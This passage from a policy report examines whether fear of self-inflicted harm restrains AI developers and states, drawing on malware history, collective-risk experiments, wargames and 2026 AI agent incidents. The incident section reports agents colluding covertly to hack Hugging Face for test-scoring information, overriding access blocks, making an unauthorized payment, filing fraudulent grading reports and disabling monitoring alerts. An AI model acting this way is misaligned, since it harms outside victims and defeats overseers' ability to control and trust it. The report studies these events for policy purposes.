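### Whether later malware spread less

EuRepoC describes NotPetya as the first in a series of disruptive operations by the same group. Four months later, in October 2017, similar malware called BadRabbit hit a Ukrainian airport and the Kyiv metro, but the security company ESET found about two-thirds of the infections in Russia. The British government later attributed BadRabbit to Russian military intelligence. If that is right, the harm NotPetya did to Russian companies in June had not made the agency noticeably more careful.

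By 2022 Russia had become more careful. Microsoft reported that Russian forces attacking Ukraine had confined their data-destroying software to particular Ukrainian networks. But their attack on a satellite company in the first hours of the invasion still cut off internet users across Europe and disabled remote control of thousands of German wind turbines.

Foreign penalties fit the timing better than blowback does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* records that the United States imposed sanctions over the attack in March 2018 and in June sanctioned Russian organisations that it accused of helping the hackers. The European Union imposed its own sanctions in 2020, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers that year. The invasion of Ukraine gave Moscow another reason for care in 2022, since a second NotPetya might have drawn NATO countries further into the war, but that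 is also fear of what other states would do. Alternatively, Russian commanders may have wanted only to disable chosen Ukrainian networks and had no use for a worm.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for restraint in spying. Stuxnet spread widely, which helped outsiders discover it. Duqu, a spying program found in 2011 that researchers attribute to the people who made Stuxnet or their close associates, did not copy itself automatically and infected very few organisations. A spy loses access once the victim notices, so spies would have reason to limit how far their code spreads even if it could do no harm at home.

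No government has explained these choices, and too little is public to tell the motives apart with confidence. But several governments are known to have carried on with such weapons after their code spread out of control, and none is known to have given them up because of damage to itself.

The leading AI powers have more to lose than North Korea or Russia did. If runaway software damaged every country in proportion to its economic output, the United States would bear about a quarter of the harm, China a sixth and Russia a fiftieth. Under the opening section's illustrative numbers, a government that put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent would hold back only if it expected to bear more than a quarter of the harm. The United States' share is about at that threshold and China's is below it. Real damage would not spread so evenly. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026,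 for example, reached particular organisations rather than a cross-section of the world economy.

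## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

Experimenters can vary a danger on a small scale and see whether people hold back, which historians cannot do with a case like the Soviet smallpox programme. They give people money, set the risk that carelessness will cost the whole group that money, and watch what happens. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which much of this research builds. Players cannot fine or otherwise sanction each other, so only goodwill and fear of the shared loss restrain them.

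### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the group. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got a contribution back.

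Each player's fair share of the target was €20. The middle columns below show what a player could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

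The failures at 10 per cent don't count against self-deterrence, because taking the chance was the right choice in money terms. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were worth the same on average. Anyone who disliked gambling therefore had a reason to pay, but only one group reached the target. At 90 per cent, paying left everyone five times better off than not paying, and half the groups still failed. The failed groups fell only slightly short, so their members had given up nearly half their money and then very probably lost the rest.

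Fear of the loss clearly made people more careful. But even when the danger was obvious and the same for everyone, fear worked only half the time, because each player could hope the others would make up the difference. The players also could not talk to each other, whereas governments can negotiate.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players negotiated before buying by proposing a target for the group and pledging an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

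When players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, every group suffered the loss, whether or not its members knew its size. These groups bought about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the others.

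The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips between them, the tenth player can reach it by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. Buying one fewer expensive chip would save €1 but lose €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters here, because even the smallest possible loss is €10.

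Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the chip's buyer, and the ordinary return adds another 5. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns 20 cents, although it is worth €2 to the group. Each player would end up €14 better off if all ten bought every chip than if nobody bought any, but no player gains by buying the expensive ones.

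The players understood the risk and accepted it. In a questionnaire after the game, their estimates of the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages, and most said they did not regret their choices.

Players were also far more likely to keep their promises when they knew the threshold. Ninety-eight per cent then bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that still failed, one person bought far fewer than promised. When players did not know the threshold, only about one in five kept their pledge, and many had used their pledges to coax others into paying more. Pledges therefore gave real assurance only among players who already had a reason to keep them.

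Nobody knows where the threshold for losing control of advanced AI lies, either in how capable the system is or in how careless its developers are. Each extra precaution lowers the risk by an unknown and possibly small amount, and the state that takes it gets only part of the benefit. A government could therefore believe that a catastrophe was likely and still reject each precaution in turn as not worthwhile.

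### How much certainty is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the range of possible thresholds, keeping the average at 150 chips and the loss at €15. According to their model, players should cooperate as long as the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. The second column below, calculated from the payoffs, shows why.

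| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

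The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably describe the same groups, so only the three middle rows add new evidence. Cooperation broke down where the model predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. When the range was ten chips wider, no group escaped the loss.

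Barrett and Dannenberg describe the effect of crossing a threshold as "a punishment imposed by Mother Nature". They conclude that it deters people when they know fairly precisely where the threshold is, and that otherwise someone has to enforce restraint. Their example of enforcement is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stay outside it.

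These games had no fines, but the payoffs show how large a fine would have to be. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 and the other nine players bought all their chips, the tenth would do the same only if the loss from a disaster were at least €95. A fine collected after the disaster would therefore have to add €80 to the existing loss of €15, while a fine on each missing chip would have to be only a little over 80 cents. As in the opening section's example, a much smaller penalty is enough if it applies to the careless step rather than the accident.

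The comparison with an AI race is imperfect. A player in a group of ten gets only a tenth of the benefit of each chip, whereas one of two rival superpowers might get half the benefit of its own precautions. Self-deterrence should therefore be stronger between states than in the laboratory.

Two other differences make it weaker. The game adds the players' chips together, so generous players can make up for a selfish one, but several careful governments may be unable to make up for one that loses control of its AI. A careless player also gains only the few euros that the chips would have cost, while a careless government may hope to win the race.

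The stakes were also tiny, and the players were students. A person who gambles with €15 might be far more careful with a country. But the gain from racing is larger too, and by the opening section's rule of thumb, only the ratio of that gain to the expected loss matters. The experiments varied this ratio. They provide the best evidence on the effect of changing one condition at a time, because Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned the students to the different versions.

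### Whether a warning restores caution

Players who are uncertain at first may learn more as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used the ten-round game, with groups of six and $40 for each player, but allowed proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed its target was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money.

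Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, a third of these uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156, and another third received one that narrowed it to $108–$132. Hurlstone and colleagues then compared how many groups of each kind had collected $120, the average target in every version.

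Ninety per cent of the groups that knew the target collected that much, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain throughout. The vague warning raised the share from 30 per cent to only 40 per cent. The precise warning raised it to 70 per cent, but with ten groups in each version, that improvement could be due to chance.

Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per player, needed for full safety. The ten groups collected $124 on average, almost exactly what the model predicts if each player thinks only of their own money. A group that paid this average still had about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Fear of the loss made these players much safer, but they stopped contributing at the point where another dollar would have reduced the giver's own expected loss by less than a dollar.

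Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people contributed more when there was a threshold at an unknown point than when there was no threshold. So a vague fear of catastrophe does produce some restraint. An AI accident or a worrying test result might serve as a warning, but it would have to show quite precisely how close developers were to losing control.

### When some players are safer than others

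Everyone in these games faces the same loss, but one version combined unequal wealth with unequal risk. In that version, cooperation collapsed when the poorer members were in greater danger. The richer members, who could best afford to prevent the disaster, gave proportionally less when they were less exposed to it. This is the closest experimental counterpart to a powerful state that expects its AI to do most of its damage abroad.

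Players who were sceptical about climate change in real life also contributed less in that experiment, although their scepticism had no bearing on the odds in the game. They may have discounted the danger or simply disliked paying for anything to do with the climate.

Unequal wealth alone has a milder effect. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports a rerun of the 90 per cent version of Milinski's game, along with a version in which members of the same group started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer members gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones. This suggests the lower risk of the rich, and not just their wealth, explains much of the worse outcome in the other experiment, though the two studies had different players.

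According to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept paying even after the group had fallen behind, while determined free riders ignored what the others said.

### Role-playing the race

Exercises with policy experts are much closer to real AI policy than laboratory experiments are, but they lack most of the laboratory's control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Players act for the governments of the United States and China and for companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying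 to develop radically transformative AI. One of the game's two purposes is to make players aware of the catastrophic risks, and players in later years already knew more about these risks than earlier players had.

The companies generally ended up racing each other anyway. They told governments that safety mattered but often gave it low priority internally. The companies then tended to side with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of trained models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Because rivals stole from each other and kept pace, several teams often reached the goal at the same time.

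Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these patterns with words such as "generally" and "often" but do not report how frequently players raced. Their evidence is what the three senior facilitators remembered when an outside specialist questioned them. The facilitators also co-wrote the paper, and people who run a game about an AI race may notice racing more readily than restraint.

When players did hold back, it was usually because a government made them. Chinese teams sometimes did this by nationalising the companies, while American teams more often formed partnerships with them. Even then, players who had agreed to slow down struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that the best outcomes often depended on an agreement that let democratic and non-democratic states keep their independence whoever built the AI first. Such an agreement reduces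 the winner's advantage, and a smaller advantage also made restraint easier in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

None of this shows that fear of one's own AI fails to restrain governments. An imaginary catastrophe does not harm the players, and they may race just to see what happens. No comparison group played the same game with a lower risk or with sanctions for racing. The games are better evidence of how a race might develop, and they suggest that players who understood the danger still looked to governments and agreements for restraint.

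### Responding after control is lost

The RAND Corporation runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants face an acute crisis for American security, and someone playing the national security adviser leads them through what it means (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The exercise closest to runaway AI is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which participants acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and had to recommend a response.

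The crisis is a wave of cyberattacks that cripples American infrastructure and kills dozens of people. According to a newsletter summary, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), the suspects range from China to terrorists to a rogue AI. Each would require a radically different response, so the officials' usual plans failed when they could not tell who was responsible. Shutting down American data centres would do little good against a Chinese attacker, and retaliating against China would be a disastrous mistake if the attacker was an AI that had escaped from an American laboratory.

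This matters for self-deterrence because a government learns caution from an accident only if it recognises the accident as its own. Officials who blamed a foreign enemy might speed up their AI programme in response. Foreign governments also cannot credibly punish a crossing without knowing whose system was responsible. But Robot Insurgency starts after the attacks have begun, so it cannot show whether fear of such attacks would have made the same officials more careful beforehand.

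In the 2026 exercises, the danger has mostly come from other people. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI in a campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players again struggled to work out who was behind the campaign in time to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and better early warning of disease outbreaks.

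On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an exercise set during a future Indo-Pacific crisis, in which an adversary was using AI to attack Army networks faster than people could defend them. According to the Army's own account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (EIN Presswire), the aim was to speed up the Army's adoption of AI agents. The exercise therefore gave participants reasons to move faster, but it gave them no occasion to ask what would happen if those agents stopped obeying the Army.

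AI companies are preparing for an accident too. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, according to the article, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). OpenAI said it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the unnamed insiders are sincere, they expect serious harm soon, yet their companies are still building AI. The planning described in the article focuses on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence any laws passed after a disaster.

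## The AI incidents of 2026: where the harm landed and what developers did

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies broke into computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for instance by running programs and visiting websites. Unlike the players in RAND's exercises, who faced an imaginary escaped AI, the developers of these agents had something real to lose. That makes the incidents a first, small test of the idea that the originator suffers first.

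Companies, not states, developed the AIs involved, which affects how to count the damage. A company loses little when its AI harms another firm, unless someone makes it pay. A government has reason to care about harm to any firm or citizen in its country. Almost all the harm from an incident can therefore fall on others in the developer's country rather than on the developer itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

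The most serious incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave its agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it builds into its commercial models, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

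Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score the test. The attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

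OpenAI's own systems suffered the first serious disruption. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents took administrator control of an internal software server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

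Hugging Face had meanwhile caught the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face later had to rebuild the affected servers but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its part in the attack after an alert about its own servers on 19 July and told the public two days later.

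In this case, the originator did suffer first. The agents had to get through OpenAI's servers before they could do much to anyone else's, and other AI systems that escape from a developer will often have to do the same. Early damage to the developer could serve as a warning if the developer understood it, but OpenAI did not understand it in time. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant, and they repaired the server and carried on.

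The attack also meets this report's definition of loss of control. OpenAI took about 12 days to stop the test after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July.

### Smaller incidents in more places

Outsiders found some of the other incidents. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. Its users had made about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents had been leaving each other messages there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, then identified 18 more websites that agents had used between May and July. The Express Tribune (2026) described this activity as closer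 to spam than to hacking.

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. These included governments and universities, partly because models doing research often go to official sources. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that American newspapers identified three federal agencies: the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A June incident at an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, also became known in September.

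In October OpenAI described four more incidents, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that in one of them a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its access. The model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. In a third case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems.

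The most recent cases stayed inside OpenAI. On 6 October a model that grades other models tried to file fraudulent reports about what it had found. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that monitors them. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

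Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Tests run by the security company Irregular produced incidents with models from Meta and Google. OpenAI's models were also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI says that the institute had given the agents internet access to make their working conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

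### Where the damage fell

The table lists the main incidents outside the tests run by Irregular and the institute.

| Developer and home country | Date (2026) | Who was affected, and where | How serious | Who discovered it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | June–July | OpenAI itself, US | Server outage; intruding agents in a research cluster | OpenAI | Rebuilding systems; loss of a research model |
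| OpenAI, US | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, US | The worst known case: theft of credentials, code and some private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Training delays, inquiries and a lawsuit |
| OpenAI, US | July | A customer of the cloud company Modal, country unclear | Agents used its application as a base for the attack | OpenAI | Part of the Hugging Face response |
| OpenAI, US | May–July | DSEwiki, Germany | About 17,000 unwanted posts | Independent researchers | Bad publicity; new disclosure rules |
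| OpenAI, US | June | Medicare portal, Australia | Unclear | Unclear | Scrutiny in Australia |
| OpenAI, US | Summer | Three federal agencies, US | Probing of government websites | OpenAI's review | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI, US | June | Government statistics website, country undisclosed | Critical, in OpenAI's rating | OpenAI | Tighter controls |
| OpenAI, US | June | Another organisation's internal systems, country undisclosed | Critical, in OpenAI's rating | OpenAI | Tighter controls |
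| OpenAI, US | 26 June | Owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, country unclear | One unauthorised payment | OpenAI, in September | Little |
| OpenAI, US | 20 September | A public chatbot service, country unclear | One unauthorised query | OpenAI, within 15 minutes | A broad pause |
| OpenAI, US | Disclosed in October | OpenAI itself, US | Loss of some monitoring alerts | OpenAI | Extra reviews |
| Anthropic, US | From April | Three organisations, countries unclear | Break-ins; malicious software on 15 systems | Disclosed by Anthropic | A halt to some tests and training |

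That makes 15 separate victims. One is the developer, four are other organisations in its country (Hugging Face and the federal agencies), and two are foreign. The countries of the other eight are uncertain.

For a company, this is poor support for the claim. The harm was uneven, but if it had been equal, OpenAI's share would have been less than 1 per cent, because it notified more than 100 other organisations. OpenAI's repairs were probably expensive compared with removing some spam from a wiki. But OpenAI itself calls the attack on Hugging Face the most severe incident, and in that attack the agents took a victim's code, credentials and private data.

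The result for a country is more favourable. Most of the victims with a known location are American, including the worst affected, whereas most of the damage from the malware attacks described earlier fell outside the country that wrote the code. The makers of Stuxnet and NotPetya chose foreign targets, but OpenAI's agents went looking for data or test answers, much of which is on American servers. A Chinese developer's agents might well go to the same places. In that case the United States would bear a large share of the harm from its own runaway agents and some of the harm from China's, while China would bear much less of either.

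The count may exaggerate the American share. OpenAI usually withholds the names of organisations that its models affected, and the newspapers that uncovered some of those names were American. More importantly, the harm was small. Nobody is reported to have died, and no bank, hospital or power grid is known to have stopped working. An AI that could do that kind of damage might spread it differently among countries.

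### Harm that the developers did not notice

A company cannot learn from damage it does not know about. Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had published by mid-October happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public.

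Some of the missing cases may be trivial, and OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to publish any of them, although the European Union's AI Act may require companies to report serious ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws mostly on what companies have made public, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

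METR's investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The researchers spent six days at the company and obtained about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the damage to OpenAI's research cluster or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The main evidence for the harm OpenAI did to itself is therefore its own account.

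Detection improved after July. On 20 September OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that the flag came after about 15 minutes, that a researcher was investigating three minutes later, and that OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than the earlier 12 days, so OpenAI had much better information for judging its risk in September than in June.

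### What the developers stopped and restarted

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work after these incidents. Much of that work involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task.

| Developer | What it stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking tests, after the server outage | 5 July | Restarted on 7 July |
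| OpenAI | The test behind the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | Still off in late August |
| OpenAI | All training and use of the main model behind the attack | 25 July | OpenAI locked the model away |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | On hold in August | Restarted on 28 August |
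| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | Announced on 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | To resume once OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | Shelved |

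The summer pauses were real but short. OpenAI restarted its largest run about five weeks after it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The pause in late September was broader and had no fixed end. Some evaluation was going on by 6 October, when the grading model tried to file its false reports, though that model may not have been one of those paused.

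OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In the laboratory experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, a warning helped most when players could learn from it fairly precisely where the danger lay. The July attack gave OpenAI precise information about certain weaknesses in its servers, which it could repair, but much vaguer information about how close its models were to doing something far worse. Consistent with that pattern, OpenAI made many specific repairs, including stricter isolation for agents under test and closer monitoring of their reasoning, and then went back to building more capable models.

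### Whether self-inflicted damage explains the restraint

The events of July allow a rough comparison, because the same test damaged OpenAI first and Hugging Face a week later. OpenAI showed more restraint in response to the attack on Hugging Face. After the outage on 4 July, when the only known damage was to OpenAI itself, it made repairs and interrupted its hacking tests for about two days. After it learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company, it withdrew the model altogether and delayed other training.

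That comparison is a little unfair to self-deterrence. By 20 July the agents had also got much deeper into OpenAI's own systems, and an alert about those systems prompted the company's investigation. OpenAI stopped the test soon after the alert, so it would probably have taken some action even if Hugging Face had not been involved, though perhaps not for as long or across as many projects.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by damage to the company itself. The break-ins it disclosed in July were all at other organisations, yet it also halted tests and paused some training.

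Self-deterrence can also arise without past damage, when a developer expects its next model to do worse. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because of what Astra would be able to do. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an interviewer that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their developers had not intended. The newsletter thezvi quotes him as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." It also praises OpenAI for having paused internal use of a misbehaving model while it built new safeguards, even though there was no outside victim.

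The best evidence for self-deterrence is OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No victim had come forward, and OpenAI gave up the income from a new product. A company has a selfish reason to do this even without a regulator, because customers will not want an agent that ignores their instructions. States have a similar reason for caution, since an army gains little from a weapon it cannot direct. But this reason applies to a model that misbehaves often enough for its developer to notice. It is a much weaker restraint on the use of a model that fails rarely but disastrously.

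### Pressure from outside

OpenAI was also under growing pressure from other people, and the dates show which of them could have influenced each decision.

| Date (2026) | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did around then |
|---|---|---|
| 16–25 July | Hugging Face goes to law enforcement | Admits responsibility; withdraws the model |
| 31 July–18 August | Letters from members of Congress | Announces a two-week training pause |
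| 28 August–3 September | Further demands for records | Restarts its largest run; begins releasing Astra |
| 4–16 September | The wiki revelations; a Senate inquiry | Publishes six more incidents |
| 20–30 September | Press reports on government websites; confirmation of a federal inquiry | Pauses work on its most capable models; shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | California sues | Says the suit singles it out |

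Formal investigations came too late to explain the first pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, after the July and August pauses had begun. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, was investigating several AI companies, but an official confirmed this only on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. So it cannot have been a response to the attack, and there is no sign that it made OpenAI more careful beforehand.

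OpenAI had reason to expect trouble even without a formal investigation. The victim had already gone to law enforcement by the time OpenAI recognised the attack as its own. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing and complained that the company had failed to notice the attack as it happened. Representative Greg Casar sent questions on 10 August and asked for the agents' logs. After OpenAI replied, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a second letter calling the answer insufficient. A coalition of state attorneys general made similar demands (Attorney General Sunday's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The August pause may have been partly an attempt to avoid worse consequences.

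The late-September pause points more strongly to outside pressure, though not conclusively. The incident on 20 September was minor: a model sent a query to a chatbot, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have lost anything. Yet OpenAI responded with its broadest pause so far. The July outage did more damage to the company, but it was back at work within days. By late September, OpenAI knew that its models' misbehaviour was widespread, which raised its perceived risk, and it was also under much closer scrutiny. On 9 September, for example, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models.

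Under the opening section's rule of thumb, a developer compares its gain with p × (sH + aF), where p is the risk, sH is the developer's own losses, and aF combines the likelihood and size of the penalty. The risk, the likelihood of a penalty and its size all rose in the same weeks between July and September, so we can't tell from the order of events how much each contributed to the September pause. The developer's own losses are the least likely explanation, because OpenAI lost almost nothing in the incident that set off the pause.

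### A penalty after the fact

The clearest attempt at punishment came last, on 16 November, when Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, alleging that they had created a public nuisance. He asked the court for restitution, the surrender of profits, an order to stop the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would come to $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR used to investigate the attack. The court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger figure, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than any fine.

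According to YAC News, the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It therefore accuses OpenAI of carelessness, the test under Shavell's negligence rule, and not just of causing an accident.

The suit also shows how punishment can discourage honesty. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and a company that sees its own admissions quoted against it may admit less next time, just as Soviet officials had reason to lie about Sverdlovsk. METR had a related worry. Its researchers write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

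A government that ran its own AI programme would escape much of this pressure. It could classify logs like those Casar asked for, it would have no customers to lose, and foreign prosecutors could not easily force it to hand over documents. It would still have to repair its servers, but in July OpenAI did that in three days and carried on.

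## What governments believe about the risk and how they have acted

Because a government faces less outside pressure than a company, its restraint depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks its own AI is. Neither the United States nor China appears to have published an estimate of that danger, so the remaining evidence is what their leaders say and do. Their statements are weak evidence, because a president can warn about runaway AI, or laugh at the idea, without giving anything up. It is more telling when a government delays a model, restricts its own companies or admits foreign inspectors, because each of these means giving up something it would not give up if it thought the danger imaginary.

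### The United States

The Trump administration's July 2025 policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, states that developers do not fully understand how their most advanced systems work, and it recommends research on making them more predictable and easier to control. But it treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to the armed forces relying on AI, and its overriding aim is American dominance of the technology. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims. They also report that a cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted for dismissal most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

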